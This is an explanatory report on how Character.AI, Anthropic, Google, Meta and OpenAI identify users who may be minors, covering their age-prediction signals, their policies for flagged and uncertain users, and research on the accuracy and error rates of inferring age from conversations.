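Anand conceded to The Verge that people would be able to get around the age checks. The number who do is unknown. Character.AI does not appear to have published how many accounts its model has flagged, and no outside group seems to have tested the ban the way Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT. Such a test would be fairly easy to run and would show whether the model flags even users who openly say they are under 18.

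Total user numbers are a poor measure of how many minors left. Character.AI had about 20 million users when it announced the ban and about 12 million monthly active users in late 2026, according to Infobae. Even if all two million known minors had left, they would account for only a quarter of that drop. The rest might include minors whom the model identified later, but also adults who refused a face scan or lost interest.

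Character.AI, which designed the ban, may soon stop running the service. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued it.

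In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the buyer. The company said the buyer was committed to high safety standards, but did not mention the ban or the age model. A judge still had to approve the sale at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and state attorneys general asked the court to postpone the hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

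Under the terms of the sale, which Character.AI expects to close around 31 December, the accounts and data of under-18 users will not pass to the buyer. The company did not explain whether this covers only users who gave an age under 18 or also those its model predicts are minors. If it covers both, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor could permanently lose her account and old conversations unless she proves her age by the closing date. The account of a minor who has not been identified as one would pass to the buyer as an adult's, including everything he has told the characters.

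## What do other chatbot providers do about users who may be minors?

Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude, while Google and Meta let teenagers use theirs with restrictions. Google also lets children under 13 use its chatbot, Gemini, if a parent turns it on. Google and Meta already estimated users' ages for their search, video and social media services, so unlike OpenAI and Character.AI, they can draw on years of activity outside the chatbot.

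### Anthropic disables the account

Anthropic asks new users to confirm that they are at least 18. According to its current help page, *Age assurance on Claude*, the company also looks for signs that a user is under 18. When it finds them, it disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, an outside company that checks ages. Yoti can estimate the user's age from a selfie, read it from an identity document or confirm it through Yoti's own app. Anthropic restores the account if the user passes.

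Anthropic announced plans to detect underage users in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5 From Trump's*. The Verge Today's *Openai anthropic teen safety chatgpt claude* reports that Anthropic was already flagging users who identified themselves as minors in a chat, and was developing a system to detect "subtle conversational signs that a user might be underage".

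The second task is much harder. A user who writes "I'm 15 and my teacher hates me" has stated an age, though a novelist might write the same sentence for a character. If a user only complains about a teacher, the system must infer an age from the subject, the tone or something else. Anthropic's help page mentions "indicators of minor activity" without listing any, so it is unclear whether the subtler system is now in use or which signs it uses.

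Anthropic also receives users' ages from app stores, which some US states now require to verify ages and share them with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that people cannot sign in to Claude's mobile app if Apple's or Google's store identifies them as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age from a store, so a 19-year-old whose parent entered the wrong birth year in a family account has to change it through Apple or Google, perhaps with the parent's help. The restriction seems to cover only the mobile app, so the same person might still be able to use Claude in a web browser.

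Anthropic uses both Yoti and Persona, but press reports differ on what each does. Gizmodo describes Persona's check of documents and selfies as age verification. SQ Magazine, reporting on the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, wrote that Yoti checks ages and Persona checks identities. Anthropic's help page on age mentions only Yoti, which supports SQ Magazine's account.

Anthropic has not disclosed what it does when the signs that a user is a minor are weak. It does not apply a strict default-to-minor policy, because it takes new users' word for their age before it has any other evidence.

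A minor whom Anthropic fails to identify gets the adult product and depends on the safeguards that apply to everyone. Common Sense Media (2026) tested those safeguards in March with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude pointed them to crisis services and kept doing so when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

The age limit applies to the consumer product Claude, not to every service that runs on Anthropic's models. Anthropic lets other organisations serve minors if they adopt certain safeguards and tell users they are talking to an AI, and it audits these organisations periodically. A 15-year-old barred from Claude might therefore use the same model in a tutoring app.

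### Google restricts accounts until it is confident

Google estimates age for a person's whole Google account. According to a Google help page, the estimate may use the account's age, its activity and any payment methods on it. Brooks (2025), in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, gave two examples of activity: the types of information a user has searched for and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched. Google does not say whether conversations with Gemini also count.

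Of all these providers, Google has the clearest default-to-minor policy. It applies protective settings to known minors and to accounts where it is "not confident" that the user is old enough for restricted content. *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* (Kroeber-Riel, 2025) describes how this works in Europe, where Google has estimated ages since 2020. Every account starts with baseline protections. If a user claims to be 18 or older, Google runs the account's information through its age-estimation model. If the model cannot confirm the claim, Google turns on its filter for explicit search results and its wellbeing tools. A user who wants mature content can verify their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

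Under these rules, the 35-year-old from the earlier examples would probably start with restrictions if she opened a new Google account in Europe, because the account would have no history to support her stated age. On ChatGPT, an adult birth date seems to be enough to avoid restrictions at first.

When Google began its US rollout in July 2025, Brooks described a narrower rule, under which Google would restrict users whom its tools estimated might be under 18. The current help page uses the broader wording and includes a warning that some settings depend on local law.

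It is less clear what Google changes in Gemini when it estimates that a user is under 18. Brooks said Google would stop personalising advertisements, switch off location history in Maps, block adults-only apps and add break and bedtime reminders on YouTube, but listed no changes to Gemini. An earlier Google post, *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents*, included "additional safeguards in our generative AI experiences" among the protections for young users, and presented age estimation as a way to apply such protections. Google therefore probably gives the minors' version of Gemini to users it estimates to be under 18, but it has not plainly said so.

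That version has extra content filters. According to Google's guide for parents, it also has protections meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, professing human emotions or playing a harmful character. Google's *The world's information, safely explored* (2026) adds that the protections prevent "relational statements", which presumably means remarks such as "I missed you". These protections resemble the rules OpenAI introduced for teenagers in August 2026. An adult placed under Google's protections by mistake could still use Gemini for most ordinary questions.

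Some features of the Gemini website work without signing in, according to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*. Google then has no account to assess, and its guide for parents describes the added filters as protection for signed-in minors. A 14-year-old could apparently avoid those filters by signing out, although Gemini's general limits on violent and sexual material would still apply.

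### Evidence from an account and evidence from a chat

A provider that predicts age from activity across the user's whole account can start before the first message. Someone opening Gemini for the first time may already have ten years of searches and videos on the same account. A provider that uses only the chat has no evidence until the user writes something, and a 15-year-old who asks only for recipes may never reveal his age.

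An account's history is also harder to disguise than what a user says in chats. A teenager who wants to pass as an adult can easily stop mentioning school in his chats, but to change an age estimate based on his whole account, he would have to change what he searches for and watches, or build up an adult-looking history on a second account.

But that history may include several people's activity. If the 35-year-old lets her son watch cartoons on her account, Google's model could count his viewing as hers, even if her questions to Gemini are clearly an adult's. The mistake would also affect her maps, advertisements and app downloads. If Anthropic misjudged her age, the mistake would affect only her use of Claude, but she would lose access to her whole account until she passed an age check.

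Chats are useful evidence of age because people tell chatbots things about themselves, including their age, that they would rarely type into a search box. If Google ignores Gemini conversations when it estimates age, a boy could tell Gemini that he is 13 and keep the adult settings, much as Common Sense Media's testers did on ChatGPT. Combining chats with other evidence, as OpenAI and Character.AI do, could make this less common.

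### Meta withdraws its characters but keeps its assistant

Meta offers two kinds of chatbot in its apps, which include Instagram and Facebook: a general assistant called Meta AI, and AI characters with their own personalities. In October 2025, teenagers could talk to a limited group of characters about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and Meta was building controls that would let parents block some or all of the characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*).

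On 23 January 2026, Meta updated that post to announce that it would temporarily stop all teenagers from using the existing characters while it built a new version. The pause covers users who gave a teenager's birthday and users who claim to be adults but whom Meta suspects of being teenagers, based on its age prediction technology. Both groups can still use the assistant, with default protections for their age. Meta updated the post again in April without announcing an end to the pause.

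Meta's decision resembles Character.AI's ban, but Meta gave a different reason, saying it wanted its parental controls to apply to the new characters. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses less on Meta's apps than on Character.AI, because Meta's assistant can still answer her questions.

Meta bases its age predictions largely on social media data. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that searches posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. Meta presents these techniques mainly as a way to find children under 13. For older teenagers, it says only that it estimates age from a person's activity.

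*Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI to tell which users are* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a fuller list of the signals Instagram uses to predict age, including which posts people like or linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. For example, someone who is always offline during school hours is more likely to be of school age.

Neither list includes conversations with Meta AI, but Meta does analyse teenagers' conversations for another purpose. Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teenager's account have been able to see the topics the teenager raised with the assistant in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Meta can therefore label chats by topic, which is the kind of signal OpenAI uses to predict age. Meta has not disclosed whether it also uses those labels to predict age.

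Meta moves suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Engadget's *Meta is using its AI age-detection tech to shuffle more young users* reported that during the first US test, adults placed there by mistake could change their settings back. Meta now requires an identity document or a selfie age check through Yoti when it suspects someone of changing their birthday to escape the protections. It is unclear which procedure applies to an adult whose stated birthday was always correct.

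The pause on AI characters was worldwide, but before May 2026 Meta had launched its technology for finding teenagers who had given adult birthdays only on Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and the UK. Meta then began extending it to the European Union and Brazil, and to Facebook in the United States. A 15-year-old in Brazil who had claimed to be 25 probably kept access to the characters for several months after the pause began.

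Meta has not disclosed what it does about users of uncertain age. It says it acts on accounts it suspects belong to minors, which implies that it accepts an adult birthday until it has enough evidence against it.

A legal settlement may lead Meta to treat users as minors on less evidence. On 26 August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories over claims that its platforms had harmed children's mental health. Subject to judicial approval, Meta (2026) promised to get better at identifying users aged 13 to 17 who give adult birthdays. Ortutay reports that the agreement sets targets for how often Meta may mistake minors for adults and requires regular outside audits. (Her article calls these mistakes false positives, although in a system that looks for minors they are false negatives.) Unless its model improves, Meta can meet a stricter target only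 by lowering its cut-off for treating a user as a minor, which would put more adults in Teen Accounts.

Meta would rather have app stores verify users' ages and pass them to every app, as the stores already do for Claude in some US states. Google, which runs one of the two main stores, objects that this would miss desktop computers and devices that families share. The restriction on Claude's mobile app also seems to miss desktop computers.

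### Removing minors or restricting them

Meta uses both approaches, depending on the user's age. If it believes an account belongs to a 12-year-old, it deactivates the account and eventually deletes it unless the owner proves their age. If it believes the owner is 15, it moves the account to the teen settings, whereas Anthropic removes users of either age.

Removing minors spares a company the work of designing and testing a second product, and it ends contact between the chatbot and any minor the company identifies. But those minors may move to a service with weaker safeguards. Like Character.AI's ban, removal also gives a 16-year-old a strong reason to hide his age.

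Wrongly removing an adult also does more harm than wrongly restricting one. Suppose a system gives each of 100 users a 30 per cent chance of being under 18. If those estimates are right, about 70 of the users are adults. A company with a teen experience could restrict all 100, and the adults would lose some features and some kinds of content. An adults-only service that removed all 100 would lock about 70 adults out of their accounts, including paid ones. It therefore has a reason to set a higher cut-off and accept that it will miss more minors.

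This may be why Google can promise protective settings whenever it is unsure of a user's age, while Anthropic has announced no such default. Character.AI falls between the two, since flagged users keep their accounts but lose open-ended chat.

| Provider | Data used | Is chat content used? | What happens to a flagged user | What happens when the system is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Account age, hours and patterns of use, topics, stated age | General topics; use of full text undisclosed | Moves to ChatGPT for Teens | "A safer experience", as of January 2026; cut-off undisclosed |
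| Character.AI | Choice of characters, logins, site activity, third-party data | Yes, according to press reports | Loses open-ended chat | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Stated age in chats, app-store age in some US states; other signs undisclosed | Yes | Loses the account until they pass an age check | Undisclosed |
| Google (Gemini) | Account age, searches, YouTube viewing, payment methods | Undisclosed | Gets protective settings across the account; effect on Gemini undisclosed | Gets protective settings until Google is confident they are old enough |
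| Meta (Meta AI and AI characters) | Social media posts, activity, friends, log-in times | Undisclosed | Moves to a Teen Account; keeps the assistant but loses AI characters during the pause | Undisclosed |

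## What can a conversation reveal about the speaker's age?

Users may give evidence of their age by stating it, mentioning circumstances typical of one stage of life, writing in a style more common among the young or the old, or chatting at hours that fit around school or a job. Researchers have tried to predict age from such evidence for about twenty years. Their software can usually distinguish a teenager from a 40-year-old, but a chatbot company has to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which is much harder.

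### Four kinds of evidence

Direct statements of age are the easiest evidence to use, but they are rare. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5 per cent contained personal information, and 1.5 per cent of those revealed the user's age, or about one in 200 of all messages. Teenagers may mention their age more often than these adults did, and any such statement can be a lie or a line from a story.

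A stated age is also easier for a chatbot to act on. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compared how models answered the same child-related questions when they had no clue to the user's age, when they had hints, and when they were told the age. Hints made every model's answers more suitable for a child, but some models improved much more than others. Stating the age worked more reliably.

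Users mention their life circumstances far more often than their age. In Zaman and Garimella's data, a quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education. A user who complains about a curfew and a maths teacher is probably at school, and one who complains about the rent and a manager is probably an adult. There are many exceptions. For example, a 17-year-old may have a manager at a Saturday job, and a 45-year-old may have homework from an evening course.

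Writing style also varies with age. Rosenthal and McKeown (2011), in *Age Prediction in Blogs*, found that younger American bloggers used more emoticons, acronyms such as "lol" and words in capitals, and wrote shorter sentences. But these patterns vary between studies. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes earlier research that found no significant relation between sentence length and age. Burger and Henderson (2006), in *An Exploration of Observable Features Related to Blogger Age*, found that younger bloggers used less punctuation, whereas Rosenthal and McKeown found that they used more, though the two studies counted punctuation differently.

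People can also keep their generation's writing style as they get older. Rosenthal and McKeown suspected this, so they sorted bloggers by year of birth. The 35-year-old from the earlier examples was about 19 when they collected the blogs, and she may still write "lol". A model trained on old data could treat that as a sign of youth.

The time of day when someone writes is weaker evidence. Burger and Henderson found that bloggers under 24 tended to post late in the evening and older ones in the afternoon. Rosenthal and McKeown found the hour of posting useless, but they did not know the bloggers' time zones. A chatbot company can usually estimate a user's time zone, so it may learn more from hours of activity, which OpenAI lists among its signals. But in Burger and Henderson's study, posting times grew later with age until 23 or 24, so a late hour would not distinguish a 17-year-old from a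 university student.

### Matching each clue to the right person

Suppose the 35-year-old asks ChatGPT at nine in the evening how to factorise x² + 5x + 6 and says the homework is due tomorrow. She then writes that Mr Harris takes marks off for skipped steps. After ChatGPT explains the method, she says she used to cry before every algebra test. Finally, she writes that her son understands it now and that she has to be up at six for her shift.

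| Clue | Careless reading | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra homework due tomorrow | The user is at school | Her son is at school |
| Mr Harris takes marks off | The user has a teacher | Her son has a teacher |
| Crying before algebra tests | The user is an anxious pupil | She was one years ago |
| A son who does algebra | The user is writing about a child, so perhaps is one | She is almost certainly an adult |
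| A shift at six | The user must be an adult | She has a job, as some 17-year-olds do |

Her last message changes the meaning of the first two. If she had closed the app after getting the explanation, a careful human reader might also have taken her for a pupil. And if a company gives its model only a topic label such as "homework", the input will leave out her son even when she mentions him.

Models often make mistakes of this kind when they describe users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human reviewers rejected or doubted 1,225 traits that models had inferred, mostly from real chats. In 54 per cent of these cases the model had overgeneralised, for instance by treating a one-off request as a lasting trait. In another 16 per cent it had inferred the trait from the subject of a task, a piece of fiction or something the chatbot had added. These percentages cover only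 the rejected or doubted traits, so they do not measure how often models go wrong overall.

Role play also introduces characters whose ages must be distinguished from the user's. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, used a language model to classify chatbots' descriptions by the character's age and, separately, by the age of the person the user plays. Neither establishes the user's real age, since a 35-year-old can play a schoolgirl and a 15-year-old can play a gangster's wife.

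### From blogs to language models

Researchers call inferring age, gender and similar traits from a text "author profiling". In an early and much-cited study, *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (2006), Schler, Koppel and colleagues estimated bloggers' age and gender from the vocabulary of tens of thousands of blogs. Their classifier picked the correct age group out of three 76 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the largest group. According to Rosenthal and McKeown, it distinguished teenagers from people in their thirties with over 96 per cent accuracy.

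The three age groups explain some of this success. *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, released by Schler and colleagues, covers bloggers aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47. It includes nobody aged 18 to 22, so it can't show how well the method separates older teenagers from young adults.

Burger and Henderson tried to distinguish bloggers under 18 from adults, but their best classifier made only a few per cent fewer errors than a rule that always guessed "adult". Rosenthal and McKeown describe a 2009 study in which software distinguished teenagers in chat rooms from older adults with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but was at best 76 per cent accurate in distinguishing them from people in their twenties. Results may not carry over between kinds of writing. In *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) tried to predict the ages of people writing abusive messages, and their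 estimates had an error margin of ten years.

These early systems had to learn from many texts by people of known age. Large language models can infer personal details without such training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, concluded that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. Its first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time across eight attributes, including income and place of birth, and 78.3 per cent of the time for age alone.

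Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through commercial software that removes names, places, dates and ages, but much of the evidence about the writers remained. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent for details that had been almost explicit, but only from 78 to 64 per cent for those that had taken some reasoning to infer.

GPT-4's 78.3 per cent accuracy for age comes from only 120 of the 520 Reddit profiles, so it is not the share of all the users whose age the model could guess. Staab and colleagues had no record of the users' real ages. They labelled the ages themselves from the profiles and tested the models only on labels they were fairly sure of, which left out most of the people whose writing revealed little about their age. In simulated chats, one copy of GPT-4 tried to get personal details from another that had instructions to hide them, and it got the age right 49.6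 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model as it processed invented conversations. The classifiers sorted users into children, adolescents, adults and older adults with up to 98 per cent accuracy. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations also reached 98 per cent. The model may still represent the user's age internally, but the accuracy of the first classifiers can't establish that. The second result also suggests that invented conversations can be full of obvious clues to age.

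### A test with minors who never state their age

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system to identify minors who never say how old they are. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, basing 4,338 on real, anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help and the other 3,990 on topics in school textbooks and adult courses or examinations.

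The study used 5,830 conversations for training and 833 for choosing between versions of the system, and held out 1,665 for the final test. The speaker's age or stage of life was explicit in the first two sets, but the test conversations gave only implicit clues. The adults in the test were deliberately difficult cases, such as university students and young adults with problems that teenagers also have.

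The system first checks whether a request calls for an age estimate. It makes one only if the request concerns the speaker's or another named participant's age, school stage or possible vulnerability as a minor. Several weak signs that agree can be enough, but a single mention of school, family or strong feelings is not. This check protects users from needless profiling, but it also means that the system may never assess some minors. Zhang and colleagues tested the check separately on 192 requests. The final version recognised 86 per cent of the requests that called for an age estimate, and 82 per cent of the estimates it started were warranted.

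The system then follows strict rules about evidence:

- Every clue must concern the current speaker. Remarks about other people, memories of school, quoted text and the chatbot's own guesses do not count.
- The system must back its decision with short quotations from the conversation.
- A school-level task or a lasting adult responsibility takes priority over weak signs such as emotion, family conflict or style. Weak signs count only if several agree and nothing stronger contradicts them.
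- The system can compare the conversation with up to three similar ones from the training set, but these cannot settle the speaker's age.

Under these rules, the 35-year-old's memory of crying before tests would not count as evidence that she is a minor, and Mr Harris would be taken to be her son's teacher. But if she left before mentioning her son, the rules would probably make her look like a minor, because a school-level task is one of the strongest signs of one.

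Zhang and colleagues improved the rules automatically. They left the underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, unchanged and had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, propose edits to its instructions. In each round, DeepSeek-V3 received the system's current mistakes, some correct answers to preserve, any new errors from its previous proposal and a record of the last three rounds. The researchers' software accepted an edit only if it improved at least one measure without making the others worse. Over three runs, it accepted 11 of 25 proposals. This process did not use the test conversations.

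The table compares the final system with the same Gemini model given a single detailed prompt.

| Measure | Meaning | Full system | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the speakers flagged as minors who were minors | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| Recall | Share of the minors whom the system flagged | 0.904 | 0.882 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low | 0.920 | 0.856 |
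| Average precision | Precision averaged over the possible cut-offs, from strict to lenient | 0.957 | 0.882 |

These scores imply that, of the 833 minors and 832 adults in the test, the full system missed about 80 minors and wrongly flagged about 52 adults. The direct prompt missed about 98 minors and wrongly flagged about 149 adults. The extra rules therefore helped adults much more than minors. Precision would be lower for both methods on a real service, where minors are usually a small share of users.

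Most of the gain over the direct prompt came from the system's original design, which had an F1 of 0.897 before any automatic revision. Automatic revision then raised the score to 0.920.

An F1 score can make a poor classifier look good. On this test, a rule that called everyone a minor would score 0.667. A smaller language model that Zhang and colleagues trained conventionally, on the conversations with explicit clues, scored lower, at 0.654. This supports the earlier worry that a model trained on minors who admit their age may miss those who hide it.

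The system had more trouble with harder conversations. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 from the test, most of them difficult, and the system's three runs scored 60, 77.5 and 65 per cent on them. Fifty adults in their twenties with no special expertise judged the same conversations and averaged 72.6 per cent. They got 83.4 per cent right on the easy conversations but only 54.8 per cent on five "boundary" cases, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Even when they were most confident, they were wrong about a fifth of the time. These results give no sign that the system beats an ordinary reader on difficult cases, though the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

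A working chatbot may not match the main results, because the conversations were all synthetic and in Chinese, and nobody tested the system on a live service. In the textbook half, the researchers labeled a speaker a minor because the conversation came from a school textbook, so the label reflects how they made the text rather than any real person's age. They mention students, workers and tenants among the adults, but not parents helping with homework, so the test may be a poor guide to how the system would classify people like the 35-year-old.

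Zhang and colleagues counted the system's answer as "not a minor" when it found too little evidence. A default-to-minor policy would treat these users as minors, which would probably catch some of the 80 missed minors and wrongly flag more adults. Zhang and colleagues mention that a deployed system could ask the user for clarification or respond more cautiously, but they tested neither. They also advise against using the system's output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions, and want uncertain cases to have human review and a way to appeal.

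### Evidence from real users

Zaman and Garimella tested age prediction on real chats, using the ages that users gave in a survey. After removing messages in which people described themselves directly, they asked a Llama 3.3 model to place each of 1,057 users in one of four age brackets, the youngest being 18 to 24. The model's F1 score, averaged over the brackets in proportion to their size, was 0.51. This was well above the 0.23 from always choosing the largest bracket, but only slightly above the 0.48 from a simpler statistical classifier.

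The model also needed a lot of text to estimate age. When it settled on the right age bracket, it had typically needed 70 per cent of the user's messages. For gender and country, it had needed only 5 per cent, the smallest amount the researchers tried. If the same is true of teenagers, a company could take months to recognise a minor who uses its chatbot only occasionally.

Many of the errors were underestimates. The model put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct bracket, partly because it associated modern interests with youth. For example, it placed some of them in younger brackets because they discussed 3D modelling software. Of the users it put in the 18-to-24 bracket, 40 per cent were older. The study included no minors and had no bracket for them, so it can't show how many of these adults the model would have placed under 18. But the mistakes with older users give a 35-year-old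 with youthful hobbies reason to worry about being judged too young.

Zaman and Garimella compared how well ChatGPT histories, Google searches and YouTube activity predicted age for 212 Indian users. ChatGPT histories did best, with an F1 of 0.54, against 0.44 for Google searches and 0.39 for videos watched. If Google does not already use Gemini conversations to estimate age, adding them might make its estimates more accurate.

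A minor who writes like someone older may go undetected. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study that tested six leading language models on texts chosen to go against the usual link between formal writing and age. The models misjudged who wrote the texts, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and asking them to explain their answers did not correct the mistakes.

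Many younger children talk to chatbots instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models classified the child as over 13 in between 2.5 and 42.5 per cent of their responses, and every model that gave ages estimated that some children aged 5 to 11 were over 18. In one case, software outside the model had garbled the recordings without warning, and the model estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties and invented reasons for those estimates.

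No published study appears to have tested age prediction on autistic people, dialect speakers or people writing in a second language. Predictions may be less accurate for these groups. Rosenthal and McKeown, for instance, counted any word missing from a dictionary as slang, which they found slightly more often among younger bloggers. That measure would also count dialect spellings, learners' misspellings and words coined by autistic adults as slang.

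Research on related tasks also suggests that such errors can affect some groups more than others. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) examined software that guesses which of several people wrote a text. The software was more likely to attribute one non-native writer's text to another when the non-native writers shared a first language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that software mistakes autistic and non-autistic writers' work for a machine's at different rates. The true difference may be larger, because some people in the comparison group may be autistic without knowing it. A company checking its age predictions for the same bias would have this problem too.

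## How often do the predictions fail, and whom do the errors affect?

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for its age-prediction system. The Wall Street Journal reported the only figure in circulation in March 2026, when it wrote that the system had at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats that figure and adds that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Errors at that rate could put millions of teenagers on the adult version.

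### What the 12 per cent figure leaves out

The reported 12 per cent error rate almost certainly means that the system missed 12 of every 100 minors it was tested on, though press accounts don't specify this. The Decoder writes that the system misidentified minors as adults "in roughly 12 percent of cases at times", and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, writes that it did so 12 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's claimed weekly users exceeded a billion by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so minors are probably about a tenth of the total. Minors mistaken for adults therefore can't be 12 per cent of all users. They are also unlikely to be 12 per cent of the accounts treated as adults', because that share would be only about 10 per cent even if the system called everyone an adult.

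It is unclear which minors those were. The prediction matters only for minors who claim to be adults. If 40 million of the 100 million had claimed to be adults, and the system missed 12 per cent of those 40 million, it would miss 4.8 million minors rather than 12 million.

The 12 per cent rate could also be too low. If OpenAI tested the system on minors who had admitted their age, who are the easiest to find, the system may miss far more of those who hide their age.

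The press accounts also omit the cut-off and the share of adults whom the system wrongly flagged. Without these, readers cannot judge whether 12 per cent is a good result, because any company can miss fewer minors by restricting more adults. The words "at times" suggest that the rate varied, perhaps as OpenAI adjusted the model, so today's rate may differ.

### The delay of adult mode

The figure became public through a dispute over OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced the plan on X in October 2025, which surprised his staff. When OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan. According to The Decoder, they argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating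 a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of "Adult Mode", which it had planned for the first quarter. It said it wanted to focus on other products, and that internal concerns and technical challenges had also played a part. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the reasons in that report: OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, investors thought the risk too high for the likely return, and some employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission. Age errors were one reason among several, and the reporting does not show that they were decisive.

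ChatGPT's app code contained plans for "age verification" of users aged 18 and over in this mode, according to the same article. If that meant a document check for everyone who wanted erotica, it would have stopped most of the minors the prediction system missed, and the 12 per cent figure would matter less to the decision. But the article also uses "age verification" for the prediction system, so the plan may have meant only age prediction.

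The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI does not appear to have released newer accuracy figures.

### Why one error rate is not enough

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users who are minors and 900 million who are adults, and the system assesses all of them. If it misses 12 per cent of the minors, it treats 12 million as adults and flags the other 88 million. The number of adults it also restricts depends on the share of adults it flags, which only OpenAI could know. The table shows three possibilities.

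| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged | All flagged accounts | Minors' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 97 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 133 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 178 million | 49% |

An error rate of 5 per cent among adults would put 45 million of them in the teen experience, and a third of all flagged accounts would belong to adults. At 10 per cent, a flagged user would be slightly more likely to be an adult than a minor, because minors make up a small share of users.

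A single accuracy figure would be no better. In the 5 per cent case, the system classifies 943 million of the billion users correctly. OpenAI could truthfully call it 94 per cent accurate, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 90 per cent accurate.

The best published result for detecting minors from conversation also depends on the share of minors among the people tested. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, half of the speakers were minors, and 94 per cent of the speakers the system flagged were minors. The system missed nearly 10 per cent of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the adults. At those rates, among 1,000 users of whom 100 are minors, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults, so 62 per cent of the flagged users would be minors. If only 20 of the 1,000 were minors, the share would fall to 23 per cent.

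The true share could be higher or lower than in the test, because most real adults are easier to recognise than the test's deliberately difficult ones, but real conversations are messier than synthetic ones.

An error rate also needs a time period, because OpenAI keeps revising its age estimates. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of adults each month. If the errors fall at random each month, about 11 per cent of adults will have been flagged at least once after a year. If the same people are flagged every month, the share stays at 1 per cent. The real pattern probably lies between the two.

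### Why ages near 18 are the hardest

Because little about a user changes on their eighteenth birthday, a system will often confuse 17- and 18-year-olds. The best measurements of this come from facial age estimation. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested software from Yoti, the company that checks ages for Anthropic and Meta. Rescorla and colleagues report that its estimates for 18-year-olds were off by only one year on average. But with the threshold set at 18, the software would accept 25 per cent of 17-year-olds as adults and reject more than half of 18-year-olds.

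Companies therefore add a safety margin above 18. A margin of two years is typical, according to the Australian trial. Yoti recommends three to five years for tightly regulated products such as gambling and alcohol.

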